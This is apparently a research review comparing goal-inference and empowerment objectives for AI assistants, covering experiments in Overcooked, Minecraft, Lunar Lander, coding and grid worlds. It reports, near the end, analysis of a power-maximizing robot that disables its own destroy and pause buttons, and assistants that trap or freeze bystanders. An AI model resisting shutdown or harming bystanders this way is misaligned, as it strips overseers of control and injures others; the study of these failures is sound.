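Reward inference also did poorly in the other kitchens. It scored one point more than the random helper in Asymmetric Advantages and about the same as the random helper in Coordination Ring. Myers and colleagues used a method called IQ-Learn, which learns to imitate somebody and then works out what reward would explain their behavior. This gives a single estimate of the reward, whereas the systems described earlier assign probabilities to several goals, which the assistant can update and hedge between.

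Overcooked is also an odd choice for studying the effects of an unclear goal, because the cook always wants to prepare dishes. An assistant that was told this would have been a useful comparison. Its score would have shown whether reward inference did badly because it estimated the reward poorly or because the assistant had trouble learning how to help.

The winning method also drew on the cook's behavior. It trained with the simulated cook, and effective empowerment depends on how the person actually behaves. In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. It had learned to follow the cook's lead without explicitly identifying a goal. The Overcooked results may therefore show the benefit of learning a partner's habits more accurately, more than they show that an assistant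 should ignore goals. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their method with real people, who may behave differently.

### Goal inference with 10^400 possible goals

In the 2020 simulations, goal inference failed half the time when its list of possible goals was every cell on a small grid. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) showed in *AssistanceZero* that a better assistant can handle far more goals. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world has 1,100 cells, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Each correct change to the building earns a point, and each incorrect change loses one.

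A neural network takes in everything the person and the assistant have done so far and, for every cell, estimates the probability that each kind of block belongs there. It also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions and picks one that does well on average under these predictions. As in the approach described earlier, the assistant acts on its whole posterior, but it uses a learned approximation instead of an explicit list of possible houses.

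Laidlaw and colleagues tested it with a simulated builder on houses it hadn't seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the builder about 27% of their actions. Real people in a study also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For instance, when it built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

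A long list of possible goals is therefore not enough by itself to make goal inference fail. Two features of the building task probably help. Houses have a lot in common, so the assistant can be right about the foundation while it is still unsure about the roof. Mistakes also do little harm, because the person can break a wrong block and the assistant learns from seeing them do it. In the block-moving grid, by contrast, a single misplaced block could end the trial.

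Results also depend heavily on the quality of the method. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simpler simulated builder. The PPO assistant built 0% of the house, and the best of several modified versions built 7%, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. The researchers think PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy score. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. From the PPO results alone, the researchers could easily have concluded that goal inference can't handle so many goals. The weak reward-inference scores in Overcooked may have a similar explanation.

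A simulated builder that roughly followed the noisily rational model matched real players poorly. It finished 79% of a house within three minutes, while people finished 25%, and it was much worse at predicting their actions than a model trained on recordings of their play. The simulated builder in the table instead combines imitation with planning, and it built at close to the speed of real players.

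### Keeping several guesses

In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to infer a person's goals by watching them work. At each step, the model proposes several possible goals and gives each a probability. In training, it earned a higher reward when its proposed goals made the person's actions likely, so nobody had to label the true goals.

In simulated homes, a helper using the best of these models sped up the person's work by 19.1%. The same model without this training sped it up by 2.3%, and a helper that pursued random goals slowed it down by 2.2%. When 12 real participants controlled the main character in the simulation, the trained model sped them up by 19.7% and the untrained one by 2.6%.

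In a grid task where the person wanted to bring two colored blocks together, the best trained model gave a speedup of 24.5%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, two much larger general-purpose models since replaced by newer ones, gave no speedup. Their guesses about the goal changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block before the task ended. Gemini 3 Flash gave a speedup of 17.7% in the simulated homes, so its failure was specific to the grid task.

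Zhang and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. When the model proposed only its single best guess, the speedup in the simulated homes fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. When they removed a training bonus for spreading probability over several goals (an entropy bonus), it fell to 5.2%. That bonus is unrelated to the person's empowerment, but like an empowerment bonus, it addresses the problem of an assistant committing to a goal too early. In these tests, better goal inference provided much of the protection a designer might want from an empowerment bonus.

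Neither *AssistanceZero* nor *MindZero* includes an empowerment assistant, so their results don't show that goal inference is better than empowerment. But they show that much better inference methods are available now than those tested in 2020 and 2024.

It isn't obvious how an empowerment assistant would behave in the building task. The person can already place any kind of block, and a finished wall reduces the number of places they can go. An assistant that maximized only the person's options might rank an empty field above a house.

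### Later tests of empowerment

Empowerment methods have also improved, but the newer tests don't compare them with strong goal inference. Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested their coding assistant on 554 competition problems, with a language model simulating the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with their assistant than with a baseline trained on the programmer's code without an empowerment objective.

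Their study with 18 people compared the empowerment assistant with an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1% of the empowerment assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's. They deleted about 10 characters per accepted suggestion from the empowerment assistant, compared with 13 from the untrained model. The study supports ending suggestions at points where the programmer has a real choice. But none of the baselines tried to infer which program the person wanted and then help write it, so the study doesn't show whether an assistant that did so would have done better.

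It also gives a reason to be careful with results from simulated people. In the simulations, the assistant worked well when trained on completions whose cumulative likelihood stayed above about 80%. That threshold was apparently too cautious for real programmers, who tended in a pilot study to prefer a version with a threshold of about 6%, which makes much longer suggestions.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) does compare empowerment with an objective that the researchers call goal inference. However, it measures the effect on a bystander, not on the person the assistant is helping. In 400 randomly generated grids, the researchers checked whether a trained assistant left the bystander with less influence than an assistant that acted at random. The shares of grids where it did were:

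| What the assistant could do | Empowerment | "Goal inference" |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighboring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighboring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives had similar effects when the assistant could do little, and the differences in the top two rows are not statistically significant. When the assistant could do more, pursuing the user's goal was much worse for the bystander. The researchers suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal.

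The label "goal inference" is misleading, though, because according to the paper's appendix, this assistant could observe the user's goal and had nothing to infer. The experiment therefore compares an assistant that ignores the goal with one that knows it for certain. The results give a reason to worry about what a confident assistant might do to other people, but they don't show how well goal inference works when the goal is unclear.

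### What the results mean for a hybrid

Goal inference looks strongest when the assistant's list of goals is short and correct, though recent systems show that it can also work with an enormous number of goals if they have enough in common. The clearest evidence against it is still the 2020 result, in which it failed in 45% of the center trials when the list omitted the true goal. Empowerment avoided that failure, but only in a small grid where the task was mostly to free the person. The improved empowerment method from 2024 worked in harder tasks, but the inference method it beat was often no better than acting at random. None of these studies compares strong versions of both approaches.

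They also provide little evidence of how well a hybrid would work, because each assistant pursued one objective from start to finish. The mixing weight in the weighted sum described earlier was always 0 or always 1. A hybrid might not match the best figures in the 2020 table, success every time in about 2.6 steps, because it would begin by favoring empowerment and would need to see the person act before the bonus could fade. In the yard example, an assistant with an entropy-based weight took four steps to commit, but in the center trials, a person with good help reached the goal in fewer than three. A hybrid might therefore spend nearly the whole trial maximizing empowerment and do little better than the 4.8 steps of the pure method. It would have more to gain in a longer task.

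A hybrid of goal inference and empowerment wouldn't necessarily score between the two pure methods. If the assistant begins by opening several exits, it can learn more about the person's goal from their first step than if only one exit were open. It could then identify the goal sooner than an assistant that had relied on inference from the start.

For assistants that learn by trial and error, a changing weight would also change what they learn. Myers and colleagues trained their assistant with a fixed reward function, and it did far worse when it valued only immediate influence. In a hybrid, the reward for the same action would depend on how sure the assistant was of the goal, and the bonus might fade before the assistant was rewarded for the later influence it was working towards. A designer would have to train the hybrid as a new system. In Overcooked, they would first have to give it a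 list of possible goals, because the weight depends on how probable the assistant thinks each goal is.

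## Has an assistant that combines the two been tested?

No published experiment appears to have tested an assistant whose empowerment bonus shrinks as its goal posterior becomes more certain. A November 2026 review by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues described work on assistance through empowerment as keeping "the human side goal free". Farhadi and colleagues reduce a robot's help as uncertainty about the goal rises, but they replace that help with the person's own command rather than an effort to widen the person's options. Studies that include both kinds of assistant, such as *NOPA* and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, ran them separately.

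Three experiments come closest, and each differs from the hybrid in several ways:

| Experiment | Knowledge of the goal | Whose empowerment | Weight on empowerment | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft copilot, Du and colleagues | Implicit, from recent inputs | Shared by player and copilot | Fixed | 20 |
| Goal-directed empowerment, Catenacci Volpi and Polani | Complete | The agent's own | Fixed for each run | None |
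| Coding assistant, Ellis and colleagues | None, only how predictable the next text is | The programmer's, roughly estimated | None, but help stops at a threshold | 18 |

### A copilot with a fixed bonus

In the video game Lunar Lander, a player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. In 2020, Du and colleagues tested a copilot for this game that wasn't given the flags' location. It estimated the value of each of the six possible thruster settings and replaced the player's choice only if that choice's estimated value was below the best one's by more than a set margin.

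Two versions of the copilot learned from a reward for landing between the flags, and one of them also received a bonus for empowerment, which the researchers measured with their variance proxy. Both could learn to guess the landing site from the player's inputs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus.

The researchers first tested the copilots with simulated pilots. They started with a pilot that could see the flags and landed successfully 58.2% of the time, then impaired it in four ways. The success rates were:

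| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Moves sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that often took wrong actions. Without the bonus, that pilot did slightly worse with a copilot than alone. Wrong inputs are misleading evidence about the landing site, so the bonus may have helped by protecting against bad inference. It may also have helped by keeping the craft steadier, which gives a pilot more time to recover from a mistake. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

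The bonus may also help slightly less than the figures suggest, because the researchers tuned its coefficient for the best results, while the copilot without a bonus had no such coefficient to tune. As they raised the coefficient, the copilot focused more on keeping the craft steady. When the coefficient was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover instead of landing, probably because it keeps earning the bonus while the craft hovers and stops earning it once the craft lands.

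In the user study, 20 people practiced for 25 games and then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers balanced the order of the copilots across participants so that practice wouldn't favor either one. Each copilot had already trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats its last action, and it kept learning as the person played. Players landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it, a statistically significant difference, although the bonus had made no difference for the simulated pilot used in training.

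A survey gave weaker support. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their agreement that the copilot made parts of the task easier at 6.4 with the bonus and 5.55 without it. This was the only one of seven differences that remained significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Participants rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. Their agreement that the copilot often overrode useful commands was 5.35 without the bonus and 4.5 with it, which is still slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

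Participants also rated whether they preferred the copilot with the bonus and whether they did better with it. The most common answer was 7, but the average was only 4.9 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Participants commented that the copilot with the bonus made the craft steadier but gave them less control of the side thrusters. The other copilot sometimes took over and flew away from the flags.

This study is the best available evidence that an empowerment bonus can improve on implicit goal inference. However, the researchers had no explicit goal posterior with which to adjust the bonus's weight. The bonus also depended on how far random inputs could move the craft, so a copilot could earn it while ignoring the player. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer objected that the researchers applied the results to empowerment in general, although the experiment tested only this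 proxy.

Later copilots took other approaches. In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), 17 people played a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls. They landed successfully in 1.8% of games when playing alone and 32.4% with a copilot that used a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise. These figures are hard to compare with those from 2020 because the controls differed, and the study did not compare the copilot with an empowerment bonus. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) builds on that copilot and uses an estimate of value to decide when to intervene, but its fallback is again to leave the person in control.

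### An agent that keeps its own options open

Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested their constrained objective in 2020 with a single agent that knows its goal. The agent looks for the mix of action sequences that gives it the most influence while keeping average goal value above a minimum.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the goal value of every short sequence of actions.
2. Give every sequence the same probability.
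3. Measure how much the outcome of each sequence stands out from the outcomes of the whole mix.
4. Update the probabilities with the formula below, and rescale them to add up to one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimate of empowerment stops changing.

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(distinctness + μ × goal value)

Step 3 calculates distinctness, and μ (mu) sets the weight given to goal value. If μ is zero, the procedure is the ordinary Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for calculating empowerment. If μ is very large, only the best routes to the goal keep any probability.

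If two sequences are equally distinct but one saves a step, each round multiplies the odds of the quicker sequence by about 1.19 when μ is 0.17. As that sequence becomes more common, its outcome stands out less, which eventually balances its advantage in goal value. The agent chooses a move by comparing the combined goal value and influence of each place it could go next.

In principle, the designer sets a minimum goal value and the algorithm finds the matching μ. But a suitable minimum differs from place to place, and Catenacci Volpi and Polani thought that a single rule for setting it would make the results hard to compare. They instead used the same μ everywhere, which brought back the fixed exchange rate between bits and goal value that a constraint can avoid.

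The tests used grid worlds where the agent lost one point per step. In one grid, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options. With μ at 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04, it stopped one cell inside, and at 0.17 it reached the goal from anywhere on the grid.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stopping as the behavior of an agent that isn't sure its goal is the real one, so it waits where it could still serve another. On this interpretation, a higher μ resembles greater confidence in the goal. The idea is close to that of a hybrid assistant, but this agent assigned no probabilities to different goals. The researchers set its apparent confidence by hand, whereas a hybrid would have to derive it from evidence.

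Another experiment tested whether keeping options open helps when the goal changes. One agent took the shortest route, through a tunnel, and the other, with μ at 0.03, took a longer route around it. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random cell, and both agents headed there. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent that had avoided the tunnel did no worse at reaching the new goal and may have done slightly better.

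That is a small benefit for a test that suits empowerment so well. The goal changed in every trial, so the results don't show how much the detour hurts performance when the goal stays where it is. The new goal could also be anywhere, which makes general freedom of movement more useful than it would be if some goals were much more likely than others.

The last experiment gave the agent two goals. The route to one crossed a cell with a penalty of 1.5 points instead of 1, and the route to the other crossed cells where the agent slipped sideways more often. The agent took the slippery route when μ was 10.2, but accepted the larger penalty to keep more control when μ was 6.7. In both cases it first went up a path that led towards both goals, and chose between them only when it had to.

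This resembles an assistant that waits before committing, but the agent gained no information by waiting. Reaching either goal would have counted as success, while a person usually wants a particular one. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that a video game companion could use their method to do a task while keeping the player's empowerment high, but they didn't build one.

### A coding assistant that stops when it is unsure

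The third experiment tests the coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained with their Empower method. It includes real users and a rule that depends on confidence.

The researchers started with 4,138 programming-contest problems and one attempted solution to each, written by a language model. They cut each solution at a random point and used an untrained copy of the assistant to estimate how likely the rest of the text was. They then trained the assistant on the text that came before the likelihood cutoff described earlier.

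The copy that judged the text could see only the code so far, not the problem. Text that is predictable from the code alone would often appear in many different programs. The method is therefore partly like hedging, where an assistant starts with the help that several goals need.

In the simulated test, the language model that played the programmer had up to 50 rounds for each problem. In each round, it accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The baselines included assistants that the researchers had trained to suggest the next 10 or 20 tokens, and untrained ones with and without a length limit. The shares of problems solved were:

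| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained on next 20 tokens | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

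Empower did best in every pairing, though its smallest lead, 2 points, is within the margin of error. Ellis and colleagues report an average improvement of 192% in their abstract, which is larger than these figures suggest. Empower's improvements over the assistant trained on the next 20 tokens range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%.

Short suggestions alone don't explain the results. When Llama simulated the programmer, it accepted more suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens per suggestion than from Empower, but it solved fewer problems. Ellis and colleagues also calculated a score that gives less credit for a solution the more text the programmer had to read and write. Empower had the highest score in all six pairings.

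Each of the 18 people in the study worked on one of two small Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. The assistants came in random order, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the baseline, limited to 20 tokens, made about 333, averaging 82 characters.

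Participants preferred Empower overall, and 17 of the 18 said they had to delete less of its work. Only 61% thought its suggestions were more relevant, which could easily be chance. People may have liked the assistant mainly because it interrupted less and left less to clean up, rather than because it understood them better.

Empower's threshold works like a switch that depends on how confident the assistant is about the next piece of text, not about what the person is trying to achieve. An assistant may be sure that the programmer wants to sort a list but unsure how they will write it, or sure of the next line without knowing what the program is for.

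Empower also differs from a hybrid in what it does when confidence is low. It stops and waits for the programmer to type, whereas an uncertain hybrid would look for an action that widens the person's options, such as clearing more exits in the yard. Empower isn't entirely free of goal inference either, because the researchers instruct the model to "try to infer what the human wants" next. The study supports handing back control at the right moment, which a hybrid could also do, but it doesn't test a bonus that fades.

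### A test that could settle the matter

None of these experiments compares a hybrid with an assistant that hedges. That comparison matters most, because hedging can also keep a person's options open. A decisive test would run at least four assistants on the same tasks:

- pure inference, which serves the likeliest goal
- expected-value hedging
- pure empowerment
- a hybrid, whose mixing weight falls as the posterior becomes more certain

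The spacecraft study suggests that a constant bonus can help, so a fifth assistant with a constant bonus would show whether fading the bonus matters. All five should use the same model of the world and have the same time to plan. Otherwise, better planning could be mistaken for a better objective.

A hybrid also needs to be compared with strong inference methods. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe their block-building robot as "maximally empowering", although it has no empowerment bonus. Because the robot treats the person's actions as deliberate signals, the person can convey any goal on its list of possible goals, whatever the robot believed at first. They prove this only for a limited class of tasks, but in those tasks a hybrid would have to beat this robot, not just one that reads actions more naively.

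Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested an alternative to the hedging in CLIPS, which picks a goal at random, weighted by the goal probabilities, and helps with that one. Hedging was safer when the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable. But in one problem where the inferred probabilities were inaccurate, hedging failed and the random method sometimes helped. If occasional random choices protect people from bad inferences as well as a bonus does, designers may not need to measure empowerment.

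The test should include three kinds of trial:

- The person's goal is on the assistant's list.
- The goal is missing, and the assistant remains unsure.
- The goal is missing, and the assistant becomes confident of a wrong one.

The bonus would stay large in the second kind and fade in the third, so an average over both could hide a serious failure. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) offers a model for running such trials with people. Participants used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm, first towards a goal already represented in the software and then in tasks with a goal or skill that wasn't. The researchers compared their method with an earlier form of assistance and no assistance. A test of hybrids should also include unassisted trials, because the spacecraft study reported no success rate for people without a copilot.

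The tasks should last long enough for the bonus to fade, and wrong help should hurt performance. It does in the grid task that Zhang and colleagues used, because a helper that starts on the wrong blocks loses time when it switches to others. Some tasks should also contain options that nobody needs, such as the irrelevant switches described earlier. Without them, widening the person's options would nearly always help.

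The averages have to include failed trials. One way to do this is to score a successful trial as γ raised to the number of steps it took, and a failed trial as zero. The average score is then an estimate of the person's goal-attainment capability. With γ at 0.99, an assistant that always succeeds in 20 steps scores 0.82, and one that succeeds half the time in 10 steps scores 0.45. If the researchers averaged the number of steps over successful trials only, the second assistant would look twice as fast.

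The number of participants needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Success rates in the spacecraft study had standard deviations of 7 and 9 percentage points. With similar variation, and assuming that each person's results with the two assistants are unrelated, about 40 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 250 people. The researchers should also tune each assistant with people who don't take part in the final test, because the threshold that worked best for Empower's simulated programmers was too cautious for real ones.

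The case for a hybrid would be strong if it nearly matched hedging and helped faster than pure empowerment when the person's goal was on the list, and clearly beat hedging when the goal was missing. The researchers would still need to check whether a hedging assistant with a longer list of goals did just as well.

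## What goes wrong while the empowerment term is in charge?

A hybrid assistant gives the most weight to a person's empowerment at the start of a task, when it knows least about them. Flaws in the empowerment measure therefore do the most damage in this phase. The assistant needs evidence about the person's goal to leave this phase, but some ways of raising empowerment stop the person from giving any.

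### Seven switches and four rooms

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed a board of useless switches that illustrates both problems. The person starts in a hub, wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps. The assistant can open the rooms or make the seven switches work, but not both. Because the switches give more empowerment (9 bits, versus 3.7 for the rooms), an assistant that maximizes empowerment enables them, and the person can't enter any room.

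Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever there are more switches than rooms, however many steps the interaction lasts. The gap also grows with time: over ten steps, the seven switches give 30 bits and the rooms about 5.4. With five or more steps, even a single switch gives more bits than the four rooms (5 against 4.4 at five steps).

The single switch wins only because this version of the measure counts whole histories, so flipping the switch on and off keeps adding to the total. If only the final state counted, one switch would give at most 1 bit, while the hub and four rooms would give 2.3 bits. But three switches have eight possible settings, or 3 bits, so they would still beat the rooms over three steps.

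The variance proxy is sensitive to noise, which could also be dangerous in this phase. One reviewer of the 2020 paper by Du and colleagues gave the example of a wheelchair that might favor jaywalking over a pedestrian crossing because jaywalking has more possible outcomes.

### Why the bonus might never fade

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example suggests that a hybrid could get stuck in the fallback phase, though they don't discuss hybrids. Suppose a hybrid considers the four rooms equally likely, and its mixing weight w is the posterior entropy divided by its maximum of 2 bits. At first w is 1, so the assistant enables the switches. The person tries to enter the room they want, and nothing happens.

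If the assistant can see only where the person is and how the switches are set, it sees the same thing whichever room the person wants. Each room keeps a probability of 25%, w stays at 1, and the assistant leaves the switches on. Leaving them on prevents the assistant from getting evidence of which room the person wants, so the bonus never fades.

A somewhat lower weight wouldn't help. Opening the rooms has a goal value of 1 and enabling the switches has a goal value of 0, so the weighted sum favors the rooms only when w is below about 0.16. For w to fall that low, the assistant would have to be about 96% sure of one room. An assistant that hedged without a bonus would open the rooms immediately, because that is the best action for all four goals.

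The assistant might escape if it could see which door the person tried, but this depends on its model of the person. The noisily rational model predicts actions from how well they serve each goal, and no action serves any goal while the doors don't work. If the assistant assumes the person knows the doors don't work, it would expect random behavior whatever the goal and learn nothing from the attempt. If it assumes the person expects them to work, a single attempt could reveal the goal.

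The person could also use the switches as a code, with one switch for each room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that this could convey at most 2 bits, enough to identify one of four rooms. That would end the fallback phase, but only if the assistant understood the code.

The 2-bit cap on empowerment described earlier would prevent this particular failure, as long as the designer also kept w below 1.

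### What a person's success reveals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term goal revelation for the average information, in bits, that an observer gains about the person's goal by watching what happens. For a hybrid with an accurate model of the person, this equals the average drop in posterior entropy, so it shows how far an entropy-based bonus can fade.

They prove that four quantities always come in the same order, from smallest to largest:

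1. a minimum calculated from individual power, which measures the person's ability to reach their possible goals
2. goal revelation
3. the influence that the person's actual behavior has on what happens
4. channel capacity, the most influence that any behavior could have

An observer who sees which goal a person reaches can guess that they wanted it. If people usually reach the goal they pursue, this guess is usually right, so success must reveal something about what they wanted. Fano's inequality converts the guess's accuracy into a minimum number of bits of information revealed.

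The amount revealed about the person's goal can't exceed the influence of their behavior, because the goal affects the world only through what they do. That influence can't exceed channel capacity, because capacity is the maximum influence over all possible behavior, including the person's own.

A high value therefore guarantees something about the quantities after it in the list, but nothing about the ones before it. Capacity can be 9 bits while revelation is zero, as with the switches. Individual power can't be high while revelation is zero. The following minimums are calculated from the formula for four equally likely goals, with no discount for delay. The exponent ζ sets how much individual power favors reliability:

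| Chance of reaching each goal | Minimum revelation, ζ = 1 | Minimum revelation, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 75% | 0.79 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits | 0 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A fallback that maximized individual power would open the rooms, and the person's first move would reveal the goal. Even if people could reach each room only 90% of the time, posterior entropy would fall from 2 bits to an average of at most 0.63 bits, and the weight w would fall from 1 to an average of at most 0.31.

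A fallback based on capacity has no such guarantee, but it may still reveal a lot about the person's goal when the environment contains nothing irrelevant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated one step in each of 50,000 random situations where every outcome was a possible goal. They found that the step revealed an average of 0.50 bits about the goal, or 85% of average capacity. But the five possible goals started with 2.32 bits of entropy, so a bonus weighted by entropy would have kept about 79% of its weight on average after that step.

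One limit of the guarantee for individual power is that the assistant may learn too late to be useful. The theorem guarantees only that the assistant could learn something by the end of the interaction. The observer in the proof can wait until the person reaches the goal, when they no longer need help with it.

The guarantee also covers only goals on the assistant's list. If the person wants a fifth room that isn't listed, the theorem doesn't establish what the assistant will learn.

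Individual power also depends on a model of how the person would pursue each goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to the modeled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. If the model assumes that people will find a door they in fact overlook, the calculated minimum will be too high.

The proof also assumes that no outcome satisfies two goals at once. For overlapping goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a different minimum, based on comparing how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve a goal by accident. If people always succeed but every outcome satisfies two of the four goals, the minimum is 1 bit instead of 2. A designer could estimate this minimum from records of real use if they show which goal each person was pursuing.

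Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show why rewarding the assistant for revealing the person's goal could fail, even though the bonus would fade as the assistant learned the goal. In their example, a person with two possible goals reaches the one they pursue 90% of the time, which reveals 0.9 bits about their goal. If the assistant swaps the controls, so that pursuing either goal leads to the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

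### Goals that cost options

A fallback that gives the person many useful options can still get in the way of a goal that requires giving some up. Du and colleagues mention a goal inside a tunnel as an example. On an open grid, a person can reach 13 cells within two steps, which is 3.7 bits of empowerment. At the closed end of a narrow tunnel, they can reach only three cells, or 1.6 bits, so moving from open ground to a goal there lowers their empowerment by 2.1 bits.

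Whether the assistant blocks the tunnel depends on how far ahead it looks. While the person is outside, an open tunnel adds places they could go, so an assistant that values only their current options would leave it open. An assistant that adds up empowerment over the whole task, and expects the person to go in and stay, has a reason to block the entrance. Making the assistant shortsighted would remove that reason, but it would also abandon one aim of the method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which is to have the assistant act now so that the person has more influence later.

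The same paper's example of a family deciding to have a child fits this pattern, because the choice is itself an option but limits later ones. In an online forum comment, Zhao adds the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree in protest. An assistant that considered only the protesters' lost options would untie them, but Zhao argues that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences, even when this reduces their empowerment.

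In a hybrid, the bonus should fade as the person walks towards the tunnel and the tunnel becomes more probable as their goal. But this works only if that goal is on the assistant's list and the assistant hasn't already blocked the way. If the way is blocked, the person may never take the steps that would have revealed the goal, and the assistant could get stuck as it did with the switches.

An assistant that maximizes individual power also has a reason to hesitate before an irreversible choice, because the choice removes the person's ability to pursue other goals. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that can do A or B but can't undo either. The person gives an order, and the robot can ask them to confirm it one or more times before acting.

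Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. If the robot acts on the first order, the person's capability for the goal they want is 0.89. One request for confirmation catches most mistakes and raises that capability to 0.96. A second request would lower it slightly by adding delay and another chance to answer wrongly, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

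This is better than refusing outright, but the result assumes that the robot commits to a rule in advance and values only the person's power at that moment. A robot that also valued the person's later power would have more reason to delay, since the person keeps the ability to choose until the robot acts.

A person may also want to get rid of the assistant. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that increases a person's power by helping them and can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently remove the power its help provides. It may disable the pause button too if the person would press either button too often or relies heavily on its help. A hybrid with this kind of bonus could therefore resist removal while still unsure what the person wanted.

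### Harm to other people

The assistant described so far counts only one person's options. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how such an assistant affects another person nearby. They later expanded the study and renamed it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

The original version used four hand-designed grids with a user, a bystander and movable boxes. The user and the bystander were each rewarded for reaching a star, and both could stand on it at once, so neither had to lose for the other to win. In one grid, the assistant blocked a hallway with a box, which reduced the bystander's influence. It did this when maximizing each of four measures of the user's influence or options, including the variance proxy.

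In the expanded version's tests on the 400 random layouts, the empowerment assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 56% of layouts, and the assistant that knew the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%, depending on the assistant's abilities. The gap was widest when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

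The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. Some created a narrow gap with the boxes and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user's goal was never in that corner. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. It did this when maximizing the user's empowerment, but not when it knew the user's goal.

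These rates depend on how the researchers built the layouts. The generator placed the user where boxes could trap them and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander usually had more to lose than the user when the assistant started moving boxes. The rates could be lower in layouts where the two started under more equal conditions.

A hybrid that behaved like the empowerment assistant at first and like the goal-directed one later could harm bystanders more as the bonus faded. If it could freeze people, the share of layouts with harm might rise from around 27% towards 96% as it became surer of the user's goal. Yang and colleagues didn't test a hybrid, so these figures are only a rough guide.

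Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also raised the bystander's reward but significantly lowered the user's. The sum gave both people equal weight, and they note that no way of setting the weights is obviously correct. The assistant would also need to know what actions every bystander could take.

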